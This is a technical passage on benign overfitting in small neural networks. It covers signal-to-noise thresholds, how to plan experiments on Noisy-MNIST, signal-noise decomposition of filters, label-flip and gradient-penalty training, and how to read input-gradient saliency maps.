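A rough derivation explains the new form. A ReLU filter's growth does not depend on how large its alignment already is, so neither signal nor noise grows faster because it is ahead, and the network learns some of both. On a new image, the signal's contribution to the score is proportional to $n\|\mu\|^2$, since all the training images have added to it. The memorized patches contribute $n$ small products with random signs, which add up to about $\sqrt{n}\,\sigma^2\sqrt{d}$. Squaring the ratio of the two contributions gives Kou and colleagues' quantity, $n\|\mu\|^4/(\sigma^4 d)$.

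A ReLU network can therefore classify new images accurately even if it has memorized a great deal of noise. At an SNR of 0.1 with 100 images and 784 pixels, $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is 1 while $n\cdot d\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^4$ is about 8. Replacing the squared response with a ReLU, the default in most software, changes both the position of the threshold and which outcomes it separates.

**Transformers.** In networks with attention (a transformer's weighting of patches), the condition again depends on the square of the SNR. Jiang and colleagues proved that a small vision transformer with one attention layer and a fixed output layer overfits benignly when $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is above some constant and harmfully when it is below another. In *Benign Overfitting in Single-Head Attention*, Magen, Shang and colleagues (2024) reached a similar condition for a simpler attention model trained on partly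 wrong labels. The model needed only two steps of gradient descent to fit the training data and still predict well. It gave high weight to the noise patches of mislabelled images while still using the signal in the others.

Magen and colleagues also assume that $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is at least 36 when there is one signal patch and one noise patch. This value is sufficient for their proof, but the true threshold may be lower. They showed that the dependence on $n$ cannot be improved for the solution with the smallest weights, because that solution fits the training data but predicts poorly if the SNR is too far below $1/\sqrt{n}$.

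The required signal-to-noise ratio also depends on the training method. In adversarial training, a researcher slightly alters each training image before every step, in the direction that most raises the loss. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, proved that for very small alterations it is still enough for $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ to exceed a constant. For moderate alterations, up to the order of the signal's length, their proof requires $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ to be of order $1/\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the training loss at which training stops. A target loss of 0.01 therefore raises the requirement about a hundredfold. Moderate alterations also cancel the attention layer's learning, so its weights stay almost uniform and the transformer behaves like a linear model.

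| Network | Deciding quantity | Pixels per patch required by the proof | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared response | n·SNR² | n⁴m for classification alone | Han and colleagues |
| Positive responses cubed | n·SNR³ | n⁴m⁴ | Cao and colleagues |
| Plain ReLU | n·d·SNR⁴ | n² | Kou and colleagues |
| Single attention head | n·SNR² | n² | Magen and colleagues |
| Small vision transformer | n·SNR² | At least n⁴/ε⁴ | Jiang and colleagues |
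| The same, moderate adversarial training | ε·n·SNR² | At least n⁴/ε⁴ | Zhang, Ding and colleagues |

The third column gives only the order of magnitude and omits further conditions. Even the least demanding entry, $n^2$, is 10,000 for 100 training images, more than twelve times the number of pixels in an MNIST digit.

### Evidence from heatmaps

One way to test such a condition is to train networks over a grid of sample sizes and signal strengths and colour each cell by its test loss. Jiang and colleagues did this with artificial images of 16 patches with 1,024 values each, using 2 to 20 training images and SNRs from 0.16 to 15.6. They counted a test loss below 0.2 as a success, and the boundary between success and failure nearly followed the curve $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2 = 1{,}000$.

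The constant 1,000 looks far too large, probably because of how the noise is defined. One of the 15 noise patches had a standard deviation of 4 and the others 0.2, and the SNR in the heatmap uses the smaller figure. If the SNR uses the larger figure instead, $\mathrm{SNR}^2$ falls by a factor of $(4/0.2)^2 = 400$ and the curve becomes $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2 = 2.5$. This conversion is derived here, and the result's closeness to the classifier's threshold of 2 to 3 may be a coincidence, since the networks are very different.

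The curve also crosses only a corner of the grid. For fewer than about 4 images, it lies above 15.6, the largest SNR tested. Along the rest of the curve, the number of images rises about fivefold as the SNR falls from 15.6 to about 7. This is some evidence for an exponent of 2, but only over a narrow range.

The heatmap for MNIST with a noisy border is weaker evidence, because its SNR of 0.2 to 2.0 is the ratio of the multipliers applied to signal and noise, not the ratio of their lengths. The ratio of lengths is about half as large if the pixels ran from 0 to 1, the noise had a standard deviation of 1 before scaling, and the border lay inside the usual frame. With 3,000 to 8,400 images, $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ then runs from about 30 to 7,700. A threshold near 2 would put the whole grid on the benign side, yet test loss varied across the grid, so the heatmap does not locate the transition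 that the theory predicts.

### Noise that differs between classes

All these thresholds assume that the noise has the same statistics in every class. *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Xu and Chen, 2025) drops this assumption. In its model, the noise patch is still random and averages to zero, but its pattern of variation depends on the label. To give an invented example, the grain might run horizontally beside every digit 0 and vertically beside every digit 1, so the texture would reveal the label even though no single noise value would.

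Xu and Chen proved that a ReLU network can use such differences. Their theorem contains a signal-to-noise condition like the earlier ones and adds a second quantity, the noise correlation ratio. For classes $k$ and $j$ it is

$$\Gamma_{k,j} = \frac{n_k\,\|A_k^\top A_k\|_F^2}{n_j\,\|A_k^\top A_j\|_F^2},$$

where $n_k$ and $n_j$ are the numbers of training images, $A_k$ is the matrix that turns independent random values into the noise of class $k$, and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The ratio is large when noise patches resemble others from their own class more than those from the other class. The network can then correctly classify unusual images, those whose noise patches trigger an especially strong response, even if the signal is weak. Memorizing noise from the training set helps with these images, because part of what the network memorizes recurs in new ones.

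If the noise is the same in both classes and the classes are equally large, $\Gamma_{k,j}$ equals 1 and the noise gives no such help. Noisy-MNIST, as Han and colleagues describe it, meets both conditions. A program could accidentally break the first by rescaling each image to a fixed overall contrast after joining the digit and the noise. Zeros contain more ink than ones, so this rescaling shrinks the noise beside zeros slightly more, and the strength of the noise then carries information about the label. The effect is tiny for faint digits but grows with $s$. Rescaling the digits before adding the noise avoids it.

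A researcher can check for such leaks by swapping noise patches between test images of different classes. If the noise is independent of the label, average accuracy should change only by chance. In photographs, the noise usually depends on the label because backgrounds differ between classes, and a network that relies on the background may predict well for the reason Xu and Chen describe.

### Planning a sweep

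Two scale factors, such as 0.1 and 0.5, can show that a classifier behaves differently at two points, but they can't show where it switches or how abruptly. A better plan is to choose the values of $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ first and calculate the scale factors from them:

$$s = \frac{\sigma\sqrt{d}}{\|z\|}\sqrt{\frac{n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2}{n}}.$$

For two classes and a squared response, the values 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 cover both sides of the estimated threshold. With 100 images, $s$ ranges from 0.05 to 0.57 for standardized pixels and from about 0.15 to 1.7 for pixels between 0 and 1. A few extra values between 2 and 5 would locate the switch more precisely. The same grid works for a diffusion model, for which Han and colleagues' theory predicts a gradual change instead of a switch.

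Each setting needs several random seeds, for both the noise patches and the initial weights. Near the threshold the two growth rates are almost equal, so a chance advantage at the start can decide whether a network learns the signal or the noise. If half the runs learn the signal and half learn the noise, averaging over seeds can make it look as if every network learned a mixture. Plotting each run as a separate point avoids this.

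Testing whether $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is the right quantity requires varying the number of images $n$ as well as $s$, because with $n$ fixed, any formula that rises with the SNR would predict a switch somewhere. The researcher could use 50, 100, 200 and 400 images, for example, with equal classes each time, and find the SNR at the switch for each $n$. These numbers are all below 784, so the noise values alone are still enough to fit the labels. Quadrupling $n$ should halve the SNR at the switch if $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ determines the outcome, reduce it by a factor of about 1.6 if $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^3$ does, and by about 1.4 if the ReLU quantity $n\cdot d\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^4$ does.

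The size of the initial weights, the noise level and the training loss at which training stops should stay fixed, since each can move the threshold. For the same reason, it is safer to change the SNR by scaling the digits than by scaling the noise. Doubling $\sigma$ and halving $s$ have the same effect on the SNR, but doubling $\sigma$ also doubles the noise's alignment with the initial filters, which gives the noise a larger advantage at the start of training.

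## Measuring signal and noise learning without pictures

Each run in a sweep over signal strengths needs at least one numerical measure of what the network learned. The simplest is accuracy on test images with fresh noise patches. On Noisy-MNIST, Han and colleagues measured about 50% accuracy at a scale factor of 0.1 and nearly 100% at 0.5. The training loss converged in both runs, so at 0.1 the classifier had fitted its 100 training images without learning enough about the digits to recognise new ones.

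Small test sets make these figures uncertain. A network that guesses at random will score between 43% and 57% about 95% of the time on 200 images, and between 48% and 52% on 3,000 images. The two classes should also be the same size. MNIST's own test set contains 980 zeros and 1,135 ones, so a network that always answers "one" would score 54%.

A network can learn noise and still have high test accuracy. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* proves this for a two-layer ReLU network trained on correct labels. If $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is a large enough constant, the network's alignments with the signal and with individual noise patches reach the same order of magnitude, yet its test error is close to zero.

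The test in that theorem is harder than usual because each test image contains the noise patch of a random training image, with fresh noise of equal strength added. Even then, the memorized noise does little harm to accuracy. But if a fixed share of the training labels are wrong, the same test reveals the memorization, because the test error is at least half that share. With 10% wrong labels in each class, the network would mislabel at least 5% of the test images.

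### Replacing one patch

Another check is to replace one patch and see whether the network's answers change. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines one such measure, randomized accuracy. It is the network's accuracy against the original labels after one part of every test image is replaced with the same part of another, randomly chosen image. For example, when each image in a two-class task contains a digit, the network relies only on the digit if replacing it lowers accuracy to 50% and replacing everything else barely changes the network's scores.

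Each image joined an MNIST digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph, pairing zeros with automobiles and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to predict the label. The networks used only the digit. Their scores still separated the classes perfectly when the photographs were random, but did not separate them when the digits were random.

Noisy-MNIST needs a slightly different procedure, derived here. Giving the test images new noise should leave average accuracy about the same, so the researcher can instead count how many individual predictions change. None should change if the network uses only the digit, and about half should change if it uses only the noise.

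Accuracy is informative on the training images, because the network may have memorized their noise patches. For two equally large classes, the expected results are:

| What the network uses | Training accuracy with fresh noise | Training accuracy with random digits |
|---|---|---|
| Only the digit | 100% | 50% |
| Only memorized noise | 50% | 100% |
| Both, each sufficient alone | Near 100% | 50% to 100%, depending on which is stronger |

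Setting a patch to zero is simpler than replacing it, but the result can be misleading. Suppose the digit raises the score for the correct class by 0.05 relative to the other class, while a fresh noise patch shifts the difference by a random amount with standard deviation 0.3. The network then classifies every image correctly if the researcher blanks the noise, but only about 57% of images correctly with fresh noise. Also, black is about −0.42 in standardized MNIST pixels, so a patch of zeros is dark grey rather than black.

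These checks measure what a network uses for its predictions, which may be less than what it has learned. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) re-examined the joined digits and photographs using spectral analysis, treating a network's top-ranked components as its most important features. It found that the networks had generally learned features of the photographs, even though replacing the photographs had not changed their predictions.

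### Alignment with signal and noise vectors

Inner products of the weights with the signal and noise vectors measure learning directly. In experiments on artificial data, Han and colleagues plotted the filters' largest signal alignment, $|\langle w,\mu\rangle|$, and largest noise alignment, $|\langle w,\xi_i\rangle|$, during training.

Real digits require a small change, because every handwritten zero has its own signal vector. For Noisy-MNIST, they found the filter that aligned best with each training image's digit, did the same for its noise patch, and averaged over the images:

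$$\text{signal} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_r|\langle w_r,\mu_i\rangle|, \qquad \text{noise} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_r|\langle w_r,\xi_i\rangle|.$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the scaled digit in image $i$. At a scale factor of 0.1, the classifier's noise measure was well above its signal measure by the end of training. At 0.5, its signal measure was higher. In the diffusion model, the two measures were of similar size at both scale factors.

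The noise measure can exceed the signal measure even before training, because an inner product grows with the length of both vectors. At $s = 0.1$, a noise patch is about ten times as long as a digit if the pixels are standardized. With 100 filters and initial weights of standard deviation 0.01, the noise measure would start at about 0.8 and the signal measure at about 0.08. These starting values are derived here, not reported. A noise measure ten times the signal measure is therefore evidence of noise learning only if the noise measure has also grown during training. Computing the noise measure again on noise patches not used in training would be a useful control, because only the difference between training patches and fresh ones reflects memorization.

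The largest alignment can also exaggerate what a network has learned. In Han and colleagues' classifier, the score is the average of the squared alignments, so with 100 filters, a single filter with an alignment of 2 adds only 0.04 to the score. Their proof addresses this by showing that the average alignment also grows. An experimenter can split the score exactly into a signal term, $\frac{1}{m}\sum_r\langle w_r,\mu_i\rangle^2$, and a noise term, which has $\xi_i$ in place of $\mu_i$, and compare their sizes.

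All these measures require the signal vectors to be known and the filters to be as large as a patch. An ordinary image network has smaller filters, whose inner product with a whole digit is undefined, so the researcher has to use accuracy and replaced patches instead.

### An experiment with artificial data

Artificial data avoid these difficulties, because all images in a class have the same signal vector. Han and colleagues used patches of $d = 1{,}000$ values. The signal patch is zero except for one value, $\mu$, which is in the first position for one class and the second position for the other. The noise patches contain standard Gaussian values. They trained a network with $m = 20$ filters on $n = 30$ images, starting from weights with a standard deviation of 0.001.

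They trained both kinds of model at five signal strengths. The table gives the classifier's results, with the first two columns calculated from the reported values of $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ where necessary.

| Signal length μ | SNR | n·SNR² | What the classifier mainly learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.75 | Noise |
| 8 | 0.25 | 1.92 | Noise |
| 10 | 0.32 | 3 | Signal and noise about equally |
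| 12 | 0.38 | 4.32 | Signal |
| 15 | 0.47 | 6.75 | Signal |

Training ran for 500 steps with a step size of 0.1. At $\mu = 5$, the classifier's noise alignment became much larger than its signal alignment within about 20 steps. Both then grew only logarithmically as the training loss approached zero, so the signal alignment remained smaller. Training accuracy was 100%, but accuracy on 3,000 test images was about 50%. At $\mu = 15$, the signal alignment became larger instead, and the classifier labelled all training and test images correctly.

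The growth rates derived for the threshold explain why the gap opens so quickly. The signal's rate is $\frac{n}{2}\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ times the noise's. At $\mu = 5$ this factor is 0.375, so the signal alignment grows only about fourfold while the noise alignment grows 40-fold. At $\mu = 15$ it is about 3.4, so the noise alignment grows about threefold while the signal alignment grows 40-fold.

The diffusion model needed 40,000 steps with a step size of 0.5. At first its signal and noise alignments both grew linearly and the loss hardly changed. Later the loss fell sharply and the alignments grew exponentially, until training reached a stationary point, where the weights stop changing. Their signal-to-noise ratio at that point was on the order of $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$, as the theory predicts. The diffusion model learned both signal and noise at all five signal strengths, without the classifier's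 abrupt change from one to the other.

Unlike test accuracy, the inner products can be measured for both models, but they are comparable only if each model has trained for long enough. After 500 steps, the classifier's alignments have nearly settled, while the diffusion model's would still reflect an early stage of training.

### Splitting a filter into signal and noise

An inner product mixes what a filter has learned with what it had by chance at the start. Cao and colleagues separate the two with the signal-noise decomposition, which gives a coefficient to each patch in the mixture that training adds to a filter. In their model, the signal patch is $\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other, and after $t$ steps of gradient descent the filter is

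$$w^{(t)} = w^{(0)} + j\,\gamma^{(t)}\,\frac{\mu}{\|\mu\|^2} + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho_i^{(t)}\,\frac{\xi_i}{\|\xi_i\|^2}.$$

Here $w^{(0)}$ is the random starting filter, and $j$ is +1 or −1 depending on which class the filter supports. The coefficient $\gamma$ measures signal learning, and $\rho_i$ measures how much the filter has memorized the noise patch of image $i$. Dividing by the squared lengths makes each coefficient roughly equal to the change in the corresponding inner product.

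All coefficients start at zero. During ordinary training, $\gamma$ never decreases, and neither does $\rho_i$ for images of the class that the filter supports. For images of the other class, $\rho_i$ never rises above zero. Inner products with noise patches can move up and down, because

$$\langle w^{(t)},\xi_i\rangle = \langle w^{(0)},\xi_i\rangle + \rho_i^{(t)} + \sum_{k\neq i}\rho_k^{(t)}\,\frac{\langle\xi_k,\xi_i\rangle}{\|\xi_k\|^2}.$$

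The last term comes from memorizing other images. For 784-pixel noise patches, each fraction in the sum is typically about 0.04 in magnitude, and it can be positive or negative. If a filter has a coefficient of 1 for each of 50 images, this term is typically about 0.25 in magnitude. A filter can therefore have an inner product of 0.25 with a patch it has not memorized at all.

To find the coefficients in an experiment, a researcher can save the starting weights, subtract them from the trained ones, and solve linear equations for the multiple of each training patch in the difference. This procedure follows from the formula but isn't from the paper. Noisy-MNIST has 100 digit vectors and 100 noise vectors. Many of the digits look alike, so the equations may not determine their individual coefficients reliably, but the combined contribution of all the digits is more stable.

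The procedure assumes plain gradient descent. Adam, another training method, rescales the step for each weight separately, so the change in a filter is no longer a sum of training patches. Even with gradient descent, the procedure needs extra terms for the diffusion model, because training also moves that model's filters along their starting directions.

### Random label flips during training

The decomposition can show why one training method generalizes better than another. Huang and colleagues studied label noise gradient descent, which starts each step from the original training labels and flips each one with a small probability $p$. They proved that, at a low signal-to-noise ratio, the method keeps noise learning at a constant level while signal learning continues to grow.

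The shape of the loss caps noise learning. Let $f$ be the network's score for a training image, positive when it favours the correct label. When the label is correct, a training step raises the image's noise coefficient by an amount proportional to $1/(1+e^{f})$, which shrinks as the network becomes more confident. When the label is flipped, which is rare, the step lowers the coefficient by an amount proportional to $1/(1+e^{-f})$, which grows towards 1 as the network memorizes the image.

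A simplified calculation, derived here, gives the level at which the two effects cancel. It assumes small steps and an image whose score comes almost entirely from its noise patch:

$$\frac{1-p}{1+e^{f}} = \frac{p}{1+e^{-f}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f = \ln\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

For $p = 0.1$ this is about 2.2, which corresponds to 90% confidence in the correct label. Without flips, the score has no such limit and keeps rising slowly throughout training.

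If every image sat exactly at this level, the average push on the signal would also be zero. The signal can still grow because the noise coefficients fluctuate more. A quantity that rises by 10% and then falls by 10% ends at 99% of its starting value, so a noise coefficient needs a slightly positive average push to stay level. Its pushes depend on the label of one image. The signal receives pushes from all the images at once, so most of the random variation cancels and the positive average makes the signal grow. This heuristic argument shows why the number of images that share a pattern matters, though Huang and colleagues' proof takes a different route.

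They tested the method on artificial data with 200 training images, 2,000 values per patch, a signal of length 2 and a noise variance of 0.25, which gives $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2 = 1.6$. With ordinary gradient descent, the training loss fell almost to zero, but the noise coefficients greatly exceeded the signal coefficients and the network predicted poorly on 2,000 test images. With 10% flips, the network predicted better even though its training loss hovered around 0.5. The noise coefficients levelled off, the signal coefficients kept growing, and test accuracy rose steadily over the 2,000 steps.

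They then varied the number of images $n$ from 100 to 700 and the SNR from 0.03 to 0.10. Ordinary gradient descent failed when the SNR was at most of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, while label flips gave perfect test accuracy over a wider range.

The results on real images are similar. The experiment on the 100 zeros and ones with noisy borders used a two-layer network with 20 filters and flipped 15% of labels at each step. Training ran for 200,000 steps at each combination of digit contrast and noise level. Label flips gave higher test accuracy than ordinary training in every combination. The same kind of network also generalized better with 15% label flips on 100 noisy CIFAR-10 photographs of airplanes and automobiles.

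Huang and colleagues also trained VGG-16, a 16-layer image network, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with noise in the fine detail. They made 5,000 passes through the data, flipping 20% of the labels on each pass. Test accuracy was higher than with ordinary training at every noise level, and the advantage grew with stronger noise. This is weaker evidence about the mechanism than the two-layer experiments, because VGG-16's small filters have no alignment with a whole noise pattern. Label flips might have improved its accuracy for other reasons, such as discouraging overconfidence.

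Permanent label errors have the opposite effect, because a label that stays wrong gives the network something fixed to memorize, whereas a temporary flip undoes part of what it has memorized. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* reports an experiment with 100 artificial images, $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2 = 20$, and a 10% chance that each label was wrong from the start. The network's accuracy on the mislabelled images, scored against their wrong labels, first fell to zero, then rose again as the noise coefficients for those images overtook the signal coefficients. An average over all noise patches could have hidden this, since most images had correct labels.

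The same coefficients appear in work on differentially private training, which limits how much any single training image influences the network, usually by adding randomness to each training step. *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective* (2025) compares the largest signal and noise coefficients under ordinary and private training. It proves that if a network memorizes noise under ordinary training, it also does so under private training, unless the privacy requirement is strict. *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD* (2025) uses the decomposition for a similar comparison at low SNR.

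### Penalizing large gradients

An earlier paper, *Per-Example Gradient Regularization Improves Learning Signals from Noisy Data* (Meng, Cao and Zou, 2023), changes the loss instead of the labels. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights separately for each training image, and adds the average squared length of these gradients to the loss as a penalty. The penalty pulls both the signal and noise alignments towards zero. Relative to how fast each alignment would otherwise grow, the pull is proportional to $\|\mu\|^2$ for the signal and $\|\xi_i\|^2$ for the noise, so at a low SNR it holds back the noise far more.

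The artificial data had 20 training images, 400 values per patch and a signal of length 1. Training lasted 1,500 steps, with the penalty switched off after 800. For noise standard deviations of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is 5, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.02. Ordinary training reached high test accuracy only at the lowest noise level. With the penalty, test accuracy approached 100% at all four levels, and the inner products showed stronger signal learning and weaker noise learning. A penalty on the gradient of the average loss did not have this effect, so the effect depends on measuring each image's gradient before averaging.

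Meng and colleagues also trained LeNet-5, a small image network with several layers, on MNIST with added noise of standard deviation 0, 5, 10 or 15. The penalty again improved test accuracy, but they reported no inner products for this network. The test images also contained no noise. As with a blanked noise patch, a network can classify such images accurately even if fresh noise would often overwhelm the signal it has learned.

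## Reading a classifier's input gradients

Accuracy and alignment give a few numbers for a whole training run, while an input gradient gives a picture for each image, with one value per pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed these pictures for a deep network trained on 1.2 million photographs. They started from a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. Close to any one image, a linear function approximates a deep network's nonlinear score. The weights of that function are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels.

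For a Noisy-MNIST image the procedure has three steps:

1. Choose a class output. Han and colleagues used the score of the correct class, $F_{-1}$ for a zero and $F_{+1}$ for a one.
2. Keep the trained weights fixed and differentiate that score with respect to all 1,568 pixels. Standard software does this in one backward pass through the network.
3. Arrange the derivatives in the layout of the image, and show both patches on one colour scale.

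An input gradient depends on which output is differentiated. Simonyan and colleagues differentiated the raw class score rather than the probability computed from all the scores, because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. Han and colleagues' classifier bases its decision on the difference $f = F_{+1} - F_{-1}$. Noise that raises both scores equally shows up in a map of $F_{+1}$ but doesn't affect the decision, so it is useful to map $f$ as well. The gradient of the probability $p$ is the gradient of $f$ multiplied by $p(1-p)$, which makes it about a hundred times smaller at 99% confidence.

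The colour scale matters just as much, because a program that scales each patch to its own brightest pixel makes a patch with derivatives 30 times smaller look equally bright. Simonyan and colleagues plotted absolute values, which hide whether brightening a pixel raises or lowers the score. A signed map shows this but needs a colour scale centred on zero. Han and colleagues do not say whether they plotted absolute or signed values.

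### The published maps

Han and colleagues show maps for six test images at a scale factor of 0.1, where the gradients lie mainly on the noise patch. At 0.5, they report that the gradients lie mainly on the digit. However, the caption for the 0.5 maps repeats the earlier figure's sentence about low signal-to-noise ratio, including its statement that the classifier learns noise. This looks like a copying error, since the text, the alignments and the high test accuracy all indicate that the classifier learned the digit.

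For ten digits at 0.1, they differentiated the output for the true class and again found mainly noise. In that network, each shared filter has a fixed output weight of +1 or −1 for each class, so the gradient map subtracts some filters.

Six images can illustrate a pattern but are too few to measure it. A map takes a fraction of a second to compute, so a researcher can average the brightness of each half over the whole test set and use the six images as examples.

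Han and colleagues use a plain input gradient, though they describe their method as similar to Grad-CAM. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) differentiates the class score with respect to the feature maps of a late layer, which record how strongly each filter responds at each position. It averages each filter's derivatives over all positions to get one weight per filter, adds up the weighted feature maps, and sets negative totals to zero. The resulting map is coarse, 14 by 14 values for some common networks, so it shows regions instead of individual pixels.

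Grad-CAM would give only two values for Han and colleagues' two-class network, because each filter has only two positions. If the feature maps are the squared responses, every filter gets the weight $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of filters per class, and each value is exactly what one patch adds to the class score. The two numbers from real Grad-CAM would therefore have shown, without a picture, whether the network had learned the digit or the noise. Neither paper includes this calculation.

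### The map of a quadratic network

Han and colleagues' classifier is simple enough to write its map down. The formula and the consequences drawn from it below are derivations, not published results. They assume the two-class network and independent standard Gaussian noise. Differentiating the class score with respect to patch $p$ gives

$$\nabla_{x^{(p)}}F_j = \frac{2}{m}\sum_{r=1}^{m}\langle w_{j,r},x^{(p)}\rangle\,w_{j,r}.$$

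Each filter adds a copy of itself to the map, multiplied by its response to the patch. The other patch does not appear in the formula, so replacing the digit with another must leave the noise half of the map unchanged. Checking this is a quick test for errors in the code.

An invented example has one filter, $w = (1, 2)$, and patches of two pixels. The signal patch is $(0.1, 0)$ and the noise patch is $(1, -1)$. The filter's responses are 0.1 and −1, so the map is $(0.2, 0.4)$ on the signal patch and $(-2, -4)$ on the noise patch. Both halves of the map are multiples of the filter, but the noise half is ten times larger and has the opposite sign. In the signal patch, the larger derivative is at the pixel whose value is zero.

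A filter that has learned the shape of a one adds that shape to both halves. On the noise half, the shape appears normal or inverted, depending on whether the filter's response to the random values is positive or negative. Speckle also makes the noise half bright, but it has a different cause. A bright noise half therefore does not by itself mean that the filters contain noise.

### The map before training

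An untrained network already produces a map that is brighter on the noise. If the filters' weights are independent Gaussian values with standard deviation $\sigma_0$, the average of the formula over random filters is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_{x^{(p)}}F_j\big] = 2\sigma_0^2\,x^{(p)}.$$

On average, the map is a copy of the input. Its length on each half is proportional to the length of that patch, so the noise half is stronger by a factor of $\|\xi\|/\|\mu\|$, or about 1/SNR. At $s = 0.1$, this factor is 28/0.94, or about 30, with pixels from 0 to 1, and 10 with standardized pixels. At $s = 0.5$, it is about 6 with pixels from 0 to 1 and about 2 with standardized pixels.

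The copy is hard to recognise in a single network. With 100 filters of 784 weights each, the norm of the random part of the map is about $\sqrt{784/100} = 2.8$ times that of the copy, and the brightest strokes of the digit stand out from the speckle by only about one standard deviation. Averaging the maps of 100 untrained networks reduces this factor to 0.28 and makes the digit easy to see, so a recognisable digit in an average over random seeds is not evidence of learning either. The random part also scales with the norm of the patch, so the ratio between the halves is 1/SNR with or without averaging.

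Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, studied a related effect in networks with one layer of random ReLU filters. They proved that with enough filters the plain gradient is random noise, while guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, approximately recovers the input image whatever the class. The filters' contributions to the plain gradient cancel because the output weights are random, with as many negative as positive. In Han and colleagues' two-class network, every filter adds to its class score with a positive weight, so the contributions accumulate. In the ten-class network they would cancel if the signs are random, leaving speckle that is still brighter on the noise patch by about 1/SNR.

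At $s = 0.5$, the untrained map is brighter on the noise and the trained map is brighter on the digit. Training has reversed the balance, which is good evidence that the network learned the signal. At $s = 0.1$, both maps are brighter on the noise. Han and colleagues show no maps from before training, and without them the published map at $s = 0.1$ is weak evidence that the network learned the noise. Their noise alignments are stronger evidence, provided these grew during training.

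Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out more generally that the comparison with an untrained network depends on the task. An ordinary MNIST image contains only a digit, so a random network's map may highlight the digit, as the correct map for a trained network does. They therefore built tasks with two objects. In one, they divided the classes into two groups, and each image joined a small photograph from each group, for example an espresso and a baboon. Only the photograph from the first group determined the label. A network fine-tuned on this task reached about 77% test accuracy, and its maps covered only the relevant photograph, while maps from a random network and from a pretrained network without fine-tuning covered both.

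Noisy-MNIST also has two regions, but one is much stronger than the other. In Yona and Greenfeld's pairs, both photographs have ordinary contrast, so neither starts with an advantage like 30 to 1. With a faint digit, the relevant comparison is the ratio of the two halves before training against the ratio after, for the same images and random starting weights.

### Training images and test images

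Han and colleagues' maps come from test images, whose noise patches were not in the training data. Under the signal-noise decomposition, a filter that has memorized 50 noise patches equally well responds to a new patch about $\sqrt{50/784} \approx 0.25$ times as strongly as to a memorized one. The calculation uses 50 patches because, in the two-class experiment, the filters for each class memorize only the noise in that class's images. It ignores what remains of the random starting weights.

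The noise half of the map is therefore about four times fainter on test images than on training images. The digit half should change little, because the test digits resemble the training digits. A drop in the noise half alone is a sign of memorization, and the researcher can see it only by plotting the training and test maps on the same scale.

On test images, a network that has memorized noise also looks the same as one that has learned nothing. A filter made of training noise acts like a random vector on new noise, so it responds more strongly to that noise than to the digit by a factor of 1/SNR, as an untrained filter does. The map as a whole becomes stronger during training, but scaling each picture to its own brightest pixel removes that difference.

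The table gives the ratios for three idealized networks at $s = 0.1$, with pixels from 0 to 1. In the table, the network that has learned only the digit has filters that match the digit's shape exactly. With real handwriting, its noise half would be relatively brighter.

| Network | Noise half to digit half, test images | Noise half to digit half, training images | Pattern on the noise half of a test image |
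|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 30 to 1 | 30 to 1 | Speckle, partly a copy of the image's own noise |
| Learned only the noise | 30 to 1 | 120 to 1 | Mixture of the training images' noise |
| Learned only the digit | About 1 to 1 | About 1 to 1 | Digit, normal or inverted |

The first two patterns look the same by eye, but a researcher who has saved the 50 noise patches used in training can tell them apart. The researcher finds the weighted sum of those patches that best fits the noise half of a test image's map, then calculates what share of that half's squared length the sum accounts for. The share should be close to 100% for a network that has learned only the noise. It should be about 6% (50/784) for an untrained network or one that has learned only the digit, because 50 random patches explain about that much of an unrelated pattern.

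### A number for each half

The gradient also gives the exact amount that each patch adds to the class score. Multiplying each derivative by its pixel's value, adding up the products over one patch and halving the total gives

$$\frac{1}{2}\big\langle x^{(p)},\nabla_{x^{(p)}}F_j\big\rangle = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{r=1}^{m}\langle w_{j,r},x^{(p)}\rangle^2,$$

which is that patch's term in the score. The factor of one half is there because the network squares its responses. In the two-pixel example, the signal patch contributes $\frac{1}{2}(0.2\times 0.1 + 0.4\times 0) = 0.01$, the square of the response 0.1, and the noise patch contributes 1. The result is the same as computing the signal and noise terms from the filters directly, but it needs only the image and its gradient.

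The contributions have an absolute scale, unlike a picture, so their growth during training can be measured. With Han and colleagues' starting weights ($\sigma_0 = 0.01$), the noise patch contributes about 0.08 to each class score before training. The digit contributes about 0.00009 at $s = 0.1$ with pixels from 0 to 1. When a trained network's loss on an image is 0.1, the correct class scores about 2.25 higher. If that difference comes from the noise, the noise contribution must have grown by a factor of almost 30 or more.

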